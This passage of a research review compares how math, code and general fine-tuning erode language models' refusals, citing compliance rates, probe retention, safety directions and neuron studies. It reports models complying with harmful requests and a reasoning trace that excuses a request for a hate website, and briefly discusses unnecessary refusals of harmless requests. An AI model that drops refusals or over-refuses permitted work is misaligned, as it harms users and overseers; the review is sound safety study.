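The finished Think model still complied more than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. But OLMo 3's developers started Instruct's imitation stage from a version of Think that had already learned to write reasoning traces. Further imitation of answers without traces, with safety examples in the data, lowered the SORRY-Bench compliance rate from 8.9% to 3.0%, so learning to reason at length had not permanently damaged the model's ability to refuse.

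None of this separates math from the other domains, because both versions trained on a mix.

### Math and code training in the Amazon study

Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR preserves safety in general. They gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets, before and after training, and scored the responses with the HarmBench judge. On average, harmful compliance fell by 3.2 points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

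The RLVR average combines results from very different starting models. The table pools the rates that Cho and colleagues report for the five datasets, weighting each dataset by its number of requests.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 9.8% | 13.8% |
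| Qwen2.5-7B, base | RLVR on math | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average drop in compliance comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialised model that fulfilled most harmful requests before RLVR. Compliance rose in all three runs that started from Instruct models, by 2.3 points on average. In the 32-billion-parameter model it rose by 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so RLVR on math probably did weaken that model's refusals a little.

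Starting from the same model, SFT weakened refusals far more than RLVR did, but it also taught the model far more mathematics. OpenThinker, the SFT model, improved from 81.6% to 93.2% on MATH500 and from four to 18 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The RLVR model reached only 82.2% on MATH500 and solved five AIME problems. A model that changes this little will keep most of its refusals under any training method.

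The choice of problems may explain why the models learned so little from RLVR. Cho and colleagues say they trained their own models on GSM8K, though an appendix lists the MATH training set. The larger model already solved 95.5% of GSM8K problems. On most of them, every attempt in a group would pass, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A more useful comparison would use harder problems and match the RLVR and SFT models on how much their math accuracy improved.

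The SFT models also imitated other models' long reasoning traces, which covered subjects beyond math. Cho and colleagues label both as mathematics models, but OpenThinker's data also included code, science and puzzles. The gap between the methods may therefore be partly due to the difference between short math problems and long traces on mixed subjects.

The compliance rate was 16.9% after RLVR on math and 15.2% after RLVR on code, a gap of 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.4. Cho and colleagues also used a model to score how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 4. On the largest dataset, the average score was 1.45 before training, 1.55 after math and 1.20 after code. Math also scored higher than code on the other four datasets. This is some evidence that math is slightly worse than code under RLVR, but different groups trained the two models, using different data and recipes, so the domain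 was not the only difference.

### What the proof about drift covers

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that RLVR should preserve safety. They treat each possible course that an answer could take as a path r, with a fixed chance of success g(r) and a fixed chance of being safe. If training with a drift penalty reaches its optimum, the new probability of each path for a prompt x is

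$$p^{*}(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where p_ref is the starting model's probability and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore shifts probability towards successful paths without inventing new ones. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the average safety of the answers stays exactly the same.

Without independence, the change in safety is at most the square root of another measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence between the new and old path probabilities. This bound is often too loose to be useful. For example, if a model goes from solving a problem half the time to always solving it, each successful path becomes twice as likely and each failed path disappears, so the chi-squared divergence is 1. The bound then allows a change of 1, from completely safe to completely unsafe.

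The experiments also used a very weak penalty, with β at 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one. At β = 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of a path that always succeeds, relative to one that always fails, by e^1,000. If these models stayed close to where they started, it was probably because they trained briefly or had little to learn.

A deeper limitation is that the proof treats every prompt separately. It describes how a model's answers to a math problem change when the model is rewarded for solving that problem. It therefore can't rule out the practical worry that training on math problems changes the model's answers to harmful requests.

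### The same math problems under both methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RLVR more cleanly by using the same problems for both. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems. For SFT, they had Qwen3-32B write solutions and kept only those with the right final answer. They made one version with long reasoning traces and one without. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

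They then tested the models on twelve benchmarks, four in each of three groups. The "other reasoning" group covers science, code, planning and medical questions. The "non-reasoning" group covers conversation, following instructions, detecting made-up facts and common sense about time. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Math | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
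| SFT with traces | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| SFT without traces | 32.3% | 45.2% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Reinforcement learning on math alone improved all three groups. SFT with traces improved math nearly as much but cut non-reasoning accuracy by more than half. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SFT with traces lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 69.2% to 70.0%. So the training method can determine whether a math-only corpus broadly damages other abilities.

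Huan and colleagues also compare more than 20 released models with a "transferability index". It divides the average relative change in another group of benchmarks by the average relative gain in math:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher on the index than SFT models, across sizes and model families. However, the index can be misleading when the gain in math is small, because the score can then be very low. In the controlled experiment, SFT without traces scored −250 and SFT with traces scored −41, even though SFT with traces lost more non-reasoning accuracy.

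Measurements of drift mostly support the idea that reinforcement learning moves a model less than SFT does. On MATH500 problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after SFT without traces. On IFEval prompts, the values were 0.019 and 0.283. When asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement learning model made 14 token choices that the base model would have ranked differently, and the SFT model with traces made 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong to a reasoning trace. Some of that gap probably comes from length, since a model that writes a trace produces more tokens that could differ.

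Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal states moved, after compressing them to two dimensions.

| Training | Math | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT with traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

On non-reasoning tasks, the internal shift after reinforcement learning was almost as large as the shift after SFT with traces, even though one model improved at those tasks and the other got much worse. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to what a model has lost.

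Huan and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning on math can preserve other abilities. It could plausibly preserve refusals too, but they did not test this, since none of their twelve benchmarks contains harmful requests.

### Training on a model's own answers

The advantage of reinforcement learning may come more from training the model on text it wrote itself than from the rewards. The later conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer between domains, whether the learning is reinforcement or supervised. If so, SFT on a model's own correct solutions should avoid much of the damage caused by SFT on another model's solutions.

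Training on another model's text can harm a model in ways that have little to do with the text's subject. A model trained on another model's answers to everyday requests can become much worse at hard math problems, even if the other model is stronger. Its accuracy falls much less on multiple-choice tests with one-word answers. The model probably does worse because it picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it badly. Lists of numbers from another model have no such style to copy, and training on them does much less damage, even though they are harder to predict. The damage also seems shallow, since a little further training on the model's own earlier answers usually restores most of the lost accuracy.

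Lost refusals might be just as easy to recover. Lyu and colleagues found that adding a safety prompt at test time restored most of the refusals a model had lost after GSM8K training. But a model can keep its usual reasoning style and still stop refusing, so accuracy on math problems is only indirect evidence.

RLVR also largely removes differences in authorship between corpora, because the model writes its own text in every domain. That may be one reason math and code were so close in the Amazon results.

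### Why some models trained by reinforcement learning still comply

Huan and colleagues trained UniReason by reinforcement learning, and it fulfilled at least 60% of the harmful requests in Yong and Bach's later survey of reasoning models. This seems to contradict the Amazon results, in which a 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled only 16.9% of harmful requests after RLVR on math.

The domain can't explain the difference, since both models trained on math. The drift penalty is not a convincing explanation either. It was very weak in the Amazon runs, and OLMo 3's Instruct and Think models kept their refusals with no penalty. The original form of GRPO includes a penalty, so UniReason may well have had a stronger one than the Amazon and OLMo 3 models.

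The starting models are a much better explanation. The Amazon model began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, while UniReason began as Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not been through chat training. Low drift keeps a model close to where it started, and UniReason started without refusal training. The Amazon runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit the same pattern, with compliance at 60% before RLVR and 39% to 51% after.

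Yong and Bach's low threshold for scoring an answer as harmful probably also adds to the gap. To find out how much reinforcement learning itself contributed, someone would need to give the same requests to Qwen3-14B-Base and score the answers the same way.

The most useful models for testing the ranking of domains may already exist. While choosing their training mix, OLMo 3's developers took an intermediate model that had been through the imitation stage and ran reinforcement learning on it separately with only math, only instruction following, only general chat, and the full mix. They compared the resulting models on reward and some ordinary benchmarks. If the intermediate model had learned to refuse, testing these four versions on harmful requests would show which domain weakens trained refusals most under reinforcement learning.

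## What changes inside the model after math, code and general training

A harmful compliance rate doesn't show why a model refuses less after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might leave that ability intact and change how the model responds to requests it identifies as harmful. Several groups have looked for the cause in the numbers a model computes while processing a request.

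In the largest of these studies, models that had lost many of their refusals still separated harmful requests from harmless ones very well. The change was in the model's state just before the answer begins. In most models, this change was much larger after training on general instructions or code than after training on math word problems, and none of the measurements yet explains why.

### Probes and directions

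At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Qwen2.5-3B, the list has 2,048 numbers. A direction is another list of the same length, and researchers often get one by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of text from the average for another:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (2, −1). A hidden state's score is its inner product with this direction, the same operation used earlier to compare gradients. The harmful average scores 5 and the harmless average scores 0. A new request with the state (3, 2) scores 4, so it is much more like the harmful requests.

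A linear probe works in almost the same way, but learns its weights w and a constant b from labelled examples:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A probe that works well shows that the hidden state contains the information. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

The choice of token also matters. After the user's request, a chat model receives a few fixed template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, but it computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token.

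### The state just before the answer

Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each aligned model at both of these positions, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then applied the same probes, without refitting them, to their 138 fine-tuned models, using 288 new requests of each kind. This tests whether a fine-tuned model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the same way as the aligned model. Fitting new probes to each fine-tuned model would show only that the information still exists in some form.

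They measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

$$d'=\frac{\text{mean harmful score}-\text{mean harmless score}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

and divided the fine-tuned model's value by the aligned model's. A result of 1, which they call a retention of 1, means that the frozen probe separates the requests as well as before.

Retention at the last token of the request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that fulfilled 91.7% of the harmful requests. As far as a probe can measure, the models still represented which requests were harmful.

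At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Retention was lower in models where compliance with harmful requests had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. On a scale where the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, a request for bank-robbery instructions fell from 1.02 to 0.52 in Llama-3.1-8B after training on Alpaca, but was at 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

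The table, drawn from the full results, compares datasets by the range of retention at the template's last token over three LoRA runs, for four of the eight models.

| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27–0.29 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.28 | 0.94–1.02 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45–0.47 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.62–0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.57–0.68 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.92–0.99 | 0.88–0.91 |
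| OLMo-2-13B | 0.29–0.34 | 0.27–0.31 | 0.45–0.53 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.86–0.93 |

The Code-Alpaca column is the most informative because the dataset is about as narrow as GSM8K but has Alpaca's format. In the first three models, its effect on the hidden state was close to Alpaca's and far from GSM8K's.

OLMo-2-13B is the model whose refusals GSM8K weakened, and GSM8K also gave it the lowest retention of any LoRA run. Low retention therefore goes with lost refusals, regardless of which dataset caused the loss. GSM8K also changed more than the last token in this model. A frozen probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, kept only 0.75 of its separation at the request's last token, compared with a median of 0.99 across all the models. GSM8K may have altered how OLMo-2-13B processes whole requests, which could help explain why this model is the exception.

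The pattern also held in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model whose compliance rates before and after training can't be compared fairly. The probes avoid that problem because they don't depend on the text the model writes. Retention was 0.60 to 0.70 after the instruction-style datasets, 0.80 to 0.89 after GSM8K and 0.97 to 1.03 after MedQA.

### Whether the change causes the lost refusals

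The change comes early in training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. This order is consistent with the change causing the loss of refusals, but doesn't prove it.

Within one model, the shift also helps to predict which requests the model answers. The Alpaca-trained Llama model listed tools for scraping email addresses, and the value for that request had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01. It refused the request about stealing personal information, for which the value stayed near 1. But it also refused the request about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, even though the value had fallen from 0.97 to 0.30.

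The probe for request length lost separation at the template's last token in every fine-tuned model. Some change at this position is unavoidable, because fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers and the model predicts the first token of each answer here. But this loss did not closely match the weakening of refusals. Median retention was 0.58 where refusals had weakened and 0.72 where they had not.

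Retention isn't a universal measure of damage. It was 0.57 to 0.76 in Qwen3-32B runs where refusals weakened, but only 0.42 to 0.50 in some versions of Gemma-3-12B whose compliance rose by 8 points or less. Training Ministral-8B on GSM8K lowered retention to about 0.70 without raising compliance. Using retention only to rank fine-tuned versions of the same model avoids most of these problems.

The test requests are another possible weakness, because the harmless ones came from Alpaca and Dolly, though not from the examples used in training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca might pull any short command towards the typical state for an Alpaca prompt, which would make harmful requests look more harmless for a reason unrelated to safety. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with requests from other sources, and retention at the template's last token was 0.46 where refusals had weakened and 0.89 where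 they had not. So this explanation can't account for most of the gap. But at the request's last token, retention fell to a median of 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals, so even there the separation was not fully intact.

A more basic limit is that this position is very close to the behaviour itself. A model about to write "1." instead of "I'm sorry" must be in a different state when it computes that token. The frozen probe is therefore much more useful for locating the damage than for explaining it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and they didn't test reinforcement learning or training on long traces.

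### Directions for reasoning and safety

Zhu and colleagues propose a cause that would apply to reasoning data in any subject. They argue that the changes that make a model better at reasoning also push it away from refusal. To test this, they extracted two directions from each Qwen2.5 model before fine-tuning:

- For the safety direction, they paired each of the 520 AdvBench requests with a fixed refusal and with a compliant answer. They averaged the difference between the model's hidden states at the end of the two conversations.
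- For the reasoning direction, they compared correct reference solutions with the model's own wrong attempts. They did this separately for four sets of competition math and science problems, then averaged the four directions.

They then compared the directions by their cosine. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and this can create spurious similarities, so they used a "whitened" cosine that corrects for it:

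$$\cos_w(R,S)=\frac{R^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}S}{\sqrt{(R^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}R)(S^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}S)}}$$

Here R is the reasoning direction, S is the safety direction and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3-billion-parameter model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the layers that the paper treats as most important for safety, it averaged about −0.13 in both models, so a change of size 1 along the reasoning direction would move the model by only 0.13 against the safety direction. In the last layers of the larger model, the cosine reached about −0.75.

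The directions may reflect more than reasoning and safety. The reference solutions and the model's wrong attempts have different authors, so the reasoning direction could partly capture writing style. The safety direction is based on a single refusal message. Because Zhu and colleagues averaged the reasoning direction over math and science, it can't show whether math opposes safety more than other subjects do.

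### How far training moves a model along the safety direction

Negative cosines show only that a conflict is possible. To see what training did, Zhu and colleagues measured how far each layer's hidden states had moved along the safety direction for harmful requests:

$$d_S=(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})\cdot S$$

For example, if the state moves from (3, 1) to (1, 1.5) and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), the displacement along it is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, a move away from refusal.

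After both models were trained on the same mixed traces, all the main safety layers in the larger one moved away from refusal, with an average displacement of −7.08. In the smaller one, some layers moved away from refusal and others towards it, and the average was −0.013. Harmful compliance rose by similar amounts in both models, so average displacement in these layers is a poor guide to how much compliance rises.

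Zhu and colleagues also report a correlation between displacement and harmfulness across individual requests, of 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger. They take it to mean that the requests that moved furthest from refusal became the most harmful. But they define a negative displacement as a move away from refusal and a higher score as more harmful, so the correlation should be negative if they are right. Unless they reversed a sign without saying so, the positive correlations imply the opposite of their conclusion.

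The runs that penalised changes to the model's representation of refusal are better evidence. The penalty applied to the squared displacement in chosen layers. The table gives the average displacement in the main safety layers (20 to 26 in the smaller model, 15 to 19 in the larger) and the harmful compliance rate.

| Model | Penalised layers | Displacement | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
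| 3B | None | −0.013 | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20–26 | +0.088 | 18.7% |
| 3B | 19–32 | +0.038 | 10.0% |
| 7B | None | −7.08 | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15–19 | +0.05 | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | +0.003 | 19.3% |

Limiting movement along the safety direction can preserve refusals, since the best version of each model complied with harmful requests no more often than before training. But the amount of movement in the main safety layers doesn't determine how often a model complies. The two penalised 7B models barely moved in those layers, yet one fulfilled far more harmful requests than the other. Zhu and colleagues found that when they held some layers in place, others could shift instead.

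The penalty also seems to have worked differently in the two models. The smaller model kept writing reasoning traces. The larger one wrote them for 18% of requests instead of 60%, and the traces it did write led to harmful answers about as often as before. The penalty may have preserved the larger model's refusals mainly by making it reason less often.

### Neurons shared by mathematics and refusal

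Yan and colleagues looked for the same conflict in single neurons, which are individual numbers in the feed-forward part of each layer. They took harmful requests and added an openly criminal purpose to each, such as a plan to use the information for malware. This made refusals much more likely. They called the neurons whose activity rose most when this purpose was added "safety-critical".

Switching off the safety-critical neurons raised harmful compliance by 13.3 points on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Math accuracy fell by 18.2 points with the safety-critical neurons off, compared with 7.3 with the random neurons off. The safety-critical neurons evidently matter for both refusals and math, but they may matter for most tasks. Without a similar test on code or ordinary conversation, these results are weak evidence of a special link with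 math.

To follow the conflict during training, Yan and colleagues defined an entanglement score. It combines the fall in the neurons' activity on harmful requests, δ_safe, with the rise in their activity on math problems, δ_math:

$$\text{entanglement}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the two changes, so it is high only if both are large. For example, changes of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.3. The researchers took eight checkpoints from a training run on GSM8K and correlated the score with the rise in harmful compliance, which they treat as a measure of forgetting. They did the same for PrOntoQA, the dataset of logic problems about invented creatures.

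| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement, GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Entanglement, PrOntoQA | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rise on math alone, GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence, GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |
| Entanglement of random neurons, GSM8K | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

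The correlation of 0.89 for Qwen3-4B is the highest of the four models. With only eight checkpoints, a correlation has to be about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and that threshold assumes the checkpoints are independent. Successive checkpoints from one run are not, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will tend to correlate.

The rise in activity on math problems alone predicts compliance almost as well as the full entanglement score. Without Phi-3.5-Mini, both measures average about 0.77. If refusals weaken because safety and math compete for the same neurons, including the fall in activity on harmful requests should improve the prediction, but it doesn't in the remaining three models.

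KL divergence, which Huan and colleagues used to measure output drift, does worse on average. In Mistral-7B, compliance tended to be lower at checkpoints with more drift. So the total amount of change does not reliably predict lost refusals.

The correlations for logic and math are similar, which fits a general effect of reasoning data better than an effect specific to mathematics. The score was also higher after training on traces with shortcuts than on traces without them, although both covered the same GSM8K problems. The kind of reasoning can therefore change the score even within one subject.

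After GSM8K training, Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B separated harmful from harmless requests less well, which seems to conflict with the frozen-probe results. Cao and colleagues found the separation intact in Qwen3-8B after training on the same dataset. Yan and colleagues trained for longer, changed more parts of the network and saw a larger rise in compliance, so the strength of the training may explain the difference. Both groups agree that the refusal signal weakens near the start of the answer when compliance rises. In Qwen3-4B, the average refusal score at the empty reasoning block, just before the answer, fell from 0.336 to 0.188.

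### Compliance and perceived harm along a trace

A reasoning model can change its approach after the answer position that the frozen probes measure. Yong and Bach tracked this change sentence by sentence in s1.1-7B, which was trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems.

They first extracted two directions from the ordinary Qwen model that s1.1-7B came from. For compliance, they gave the model safety-related questions with instructions either to help with everything or to refuse everything, and subtracted the average states. For perceived harm, they told it to classify every request as unsafe or every request as safe. They then scored the hidden state h at each layer l by its projection onto that layer's direction v:

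$$\text{projection}_l=\frac{\langle h_l,v_l\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

where V joins the directions from all the layers into one long list.

Before writing any reasoning trace, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score on harmful requests, while the ordinary model's score was strongly negative. The gap appeared in the later layers. This agrees with the frozen-probe results, in which reasoning training also changed the model's state before it wrote anything.

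The perceived-harm score at this point is less reliable because it depends on which text is used to build the direction. Both models appeared to represent the requests as safe when Yong and Bach built the direction from the model's answers, but as unsafe when they built it from the prompts.

The changes within a trace are more consistent. In one example, a user asks how to create a website promoting white supremacy. The model first writes that this is illegal in many places, then that the user may be curious or writing a story. At sentences that offer a harmless explanation like this, the compliance score rises and the perceived-harm score falls.

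To check that the excuse itself was responsible, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite 102 of these sentences until none contained an excuse. They kept everything before each sentence the same.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten, without one | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The scores could still reflect the sentence's content rather than what drives the answer, because a sentence about harmless research will look less harmful. Yong and Bach partly address this with a second experiment, in which they artificially shifted the hidden states after an excuse back towards perceived harm. Without this change, about 90% of the answers gave an accurate outline of how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as they increased the shift, so the state that the direction captures can affect the answer.

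This is compatible with the finding that harmfulness remains readable at the request's last token, because a model can represent a request as harmful when it reads it and then move away from that assessment over the next twenty sentences.

### What each account predicts about domain

If better reasoning itself makes a model less likely to refuse, math-only and mixed traces should both weaken refusals, roughly in proportion to how much they improve reasoning. The similar results for math and logic and the opposed directions in the Qwen2.5 models fit this explanation, but most of the other evidence doesn't. Alpaca and Dolly teach little difficult reasoning, yet they damaged refusals far more than GSM8K did in most of the grid.

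The runs by Zhu and colleagues don't show such a link either. Training on mixed traces raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 38.4% to 46.7% in one run and 44.2% in the other, and the model didn't lose its refusals in either. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same questions fell slightly, from 29.7% to 28.6%, while its compliance with harmful requests doubled. A narrower claim, that certain habits of reasoning conflict with refusal, remains plausible.

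If the main change is at the start of the answer, format should matter more than subject. This fits the data on short answers much better. It would explain why Code-Alpaca resembles Alpaca, why numbering the answers made ordinary Alpaca examples so damaging, and why questions about household objects became harmful when rewritten as instructions. It does not explain GSM8K in OLMo-2-13B, where the expected internal change appeared without a reason in the format. No one has tested the idea directly by applying the frozen probes to the same problems written in two formats.

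Reasoning traces add a second place where refusals can fail. A model that opens with a trace has already skipped the usual refusal, and an excuse later in the trace can then make it more likely to help. This would fit the mixed-trace models whose harmful answers nearly all followed a trace.

Whether math traces cause a larger internal change than code or mixed traces is still unknown. Only Cao and colleagues compared math, code and general data under the same recipe, but their training answers had no long traces. Zhu and colleagues measured displacement after training on mixed traces, but reported only test scores for the model trained on MetaMathQA. Yan and colleagues compared math with logic but not with code. Yong and Bach tested the behaviour of a math model and a code model, but ran their main internal analysis on s1.1-7B, which is neither.

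## Whether variety protects refusal, or only the safety examples in the mix

The results so far give little support to the idea that training on a mixed corpus damages refusals less than training on math alone. AM-DeepSeek, a mixed corpus, did more damage than the math-only MetaMathQA, and the low compliance of OLMo 3's mixed reinforcement learning run may come from its instruction-following prompts.

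Even where mixing does help, variety may not be the reason. A mixed corpus could protect refusals in three ways:

- If the total amount of training is fixed, the model trains on less math.
- General examples may rehearse the model's earlier behaviour as a chat assistant, so that it forgets less of it, including its refusals.
- The mix may contain refusals, which train the model to refuse directly.

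There is good evidence that including refusals in the training mix helps preserve them. Training on less math probably helps little unless the cut is very large. Rehearsal with harmless data alone is almost untested.

### Replacing math and adding to it

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 training examples, all of them math, and makes one pass over them. The developer could replace half of the math with general data, which stays within the budget, or add general data to all of the math, which exceeds it. These are different experiments, and a run on half the math alone helps to interpret them.

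| Run | Math examples | General examples | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math only | 10,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Replacement | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Addition | 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Half the math | 5,000 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the math-only model fulfils 30% of harmful requests and the replacement model fulfils 15%. The drop could be due to the general data or to the smaller amount of math. If the model trained on half the math also fulfils 15%, the general data didn't help, but if it fulfils 29%, the general data accounts for nearly all of the drop. The addition run tests general data more directly because the amount of math stays the same, although its 100 extra updates could themselves weaken refusals.

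Halving the math is unlikely to help much if most of the damage happens early. He et al. measured 41% harmful compliance after training on only 100 GSM8K problems, and the replacement run above would still contain 5,000. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tracked Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a much longer run on GSM8K. The model complied with 10.5% of harmful requests from WildJailbreak before training, 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000. Stopping at 3,000 steps would have cut the math by more than half but avoided only 1.4 points of the 12.4-point rise.

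### Harmless variety without refusals

A direct test of rehearsal would train a model on a fixed set of math problems plus general data that contains no refusals, then measure how often it complies with harmful requests. No such experiment appears to have been published.

Mixing in general data is a common way to preserve a model's other abilities. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting, adds about 30,000 general examples when it trains models on a specialist domain. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) combines medical questions with general data, which makes up 83% of the mix, and tests the model's general knowledge. A model can keep its general knowledge and still lose its refusals, so good results on such tests are weak evidence of safety.

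The choice of general data would matter a lot. In most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested, training on Alpaca weakened refusals and training on GSM8K did not, so adding Alpaca to GSM8K would probably weaken them. General data written by the model itself might reinforce its earlier behaviour better than Alpaca, whose answers came from a different model.

The closest evidence on whether varied harmless data protects refusal comes from training on several tasks in sequence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples each of code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 5.8% to an average of 33.5% in Llama and from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% in Mistral. The rate ended higher than it started in all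 12 sequences.

The order of the tasks made a large difference. Llama's compliance rate was only 10.4% after training on science questions when they came first, but averaged 47.7% at the end of the two sequences in which they came last. Training on code alone, in three stages, raised compliance by 22.9 points in Llama and 17.5 in Mistral, not far from the average rises after the varied sequences. But the code runs used a third as many examples in total, so this isn't a fair test of variety. A shuffled mix could also behave differently from a sequence, in which the last dataset may overwrite what the model learned earlier.

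Other experiments add harmless data to safety training:

- *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept a set of harmful training prompts fixed and added an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 5.1%. The model also refused far fewer harmless requests.
- *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) mixed general data into preference training. Every mix that included it produced a less safe model than safety data alone.
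- *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) trained a small Portuguese model on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, and varied the general share of the mix from 10% to 60%. The model passed all 16 safety tests with up to 30% general data and failed one or two with more. With so few tests, that could be chance.
- *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that adding harmless data greatly reduced unnecessary refusals in reasoning models, while harmful compliance stayed between 4.0% and 7.3%.

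In these experiments, harmless data mostly made models refuse less often, both when they should have refused and when they shouldn't have. This makes it less likely that variety alone strengthens refusals. But the models were being taught to refuse, so the results don't show whether harmless data could offset any loss of refusals from math training.

### Refusals already present in general datasets

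A developer who mixes general data into a math corpus may be adding refusals without knowing it. Before their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases and removed 1,902 possibly safety-related examples from Alpaca (about 3.7% of the dataset) and 387 from Dolly (about 2.6%). They did this to represent a customer who had taken no safety precautions, but corpora used in practice may keep such examples.

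In the replacement run above, 5,000 general examples from the original Alpaca would include about 180 of these items, and 5,000 from the original Dolly about 130. Some may not be refusals, since a phrase search is crude. But if this mix did less damage than math alone, an effect of the refusals could easily be attributed to variety. Running the same mix with and without these items would separate the two effects.

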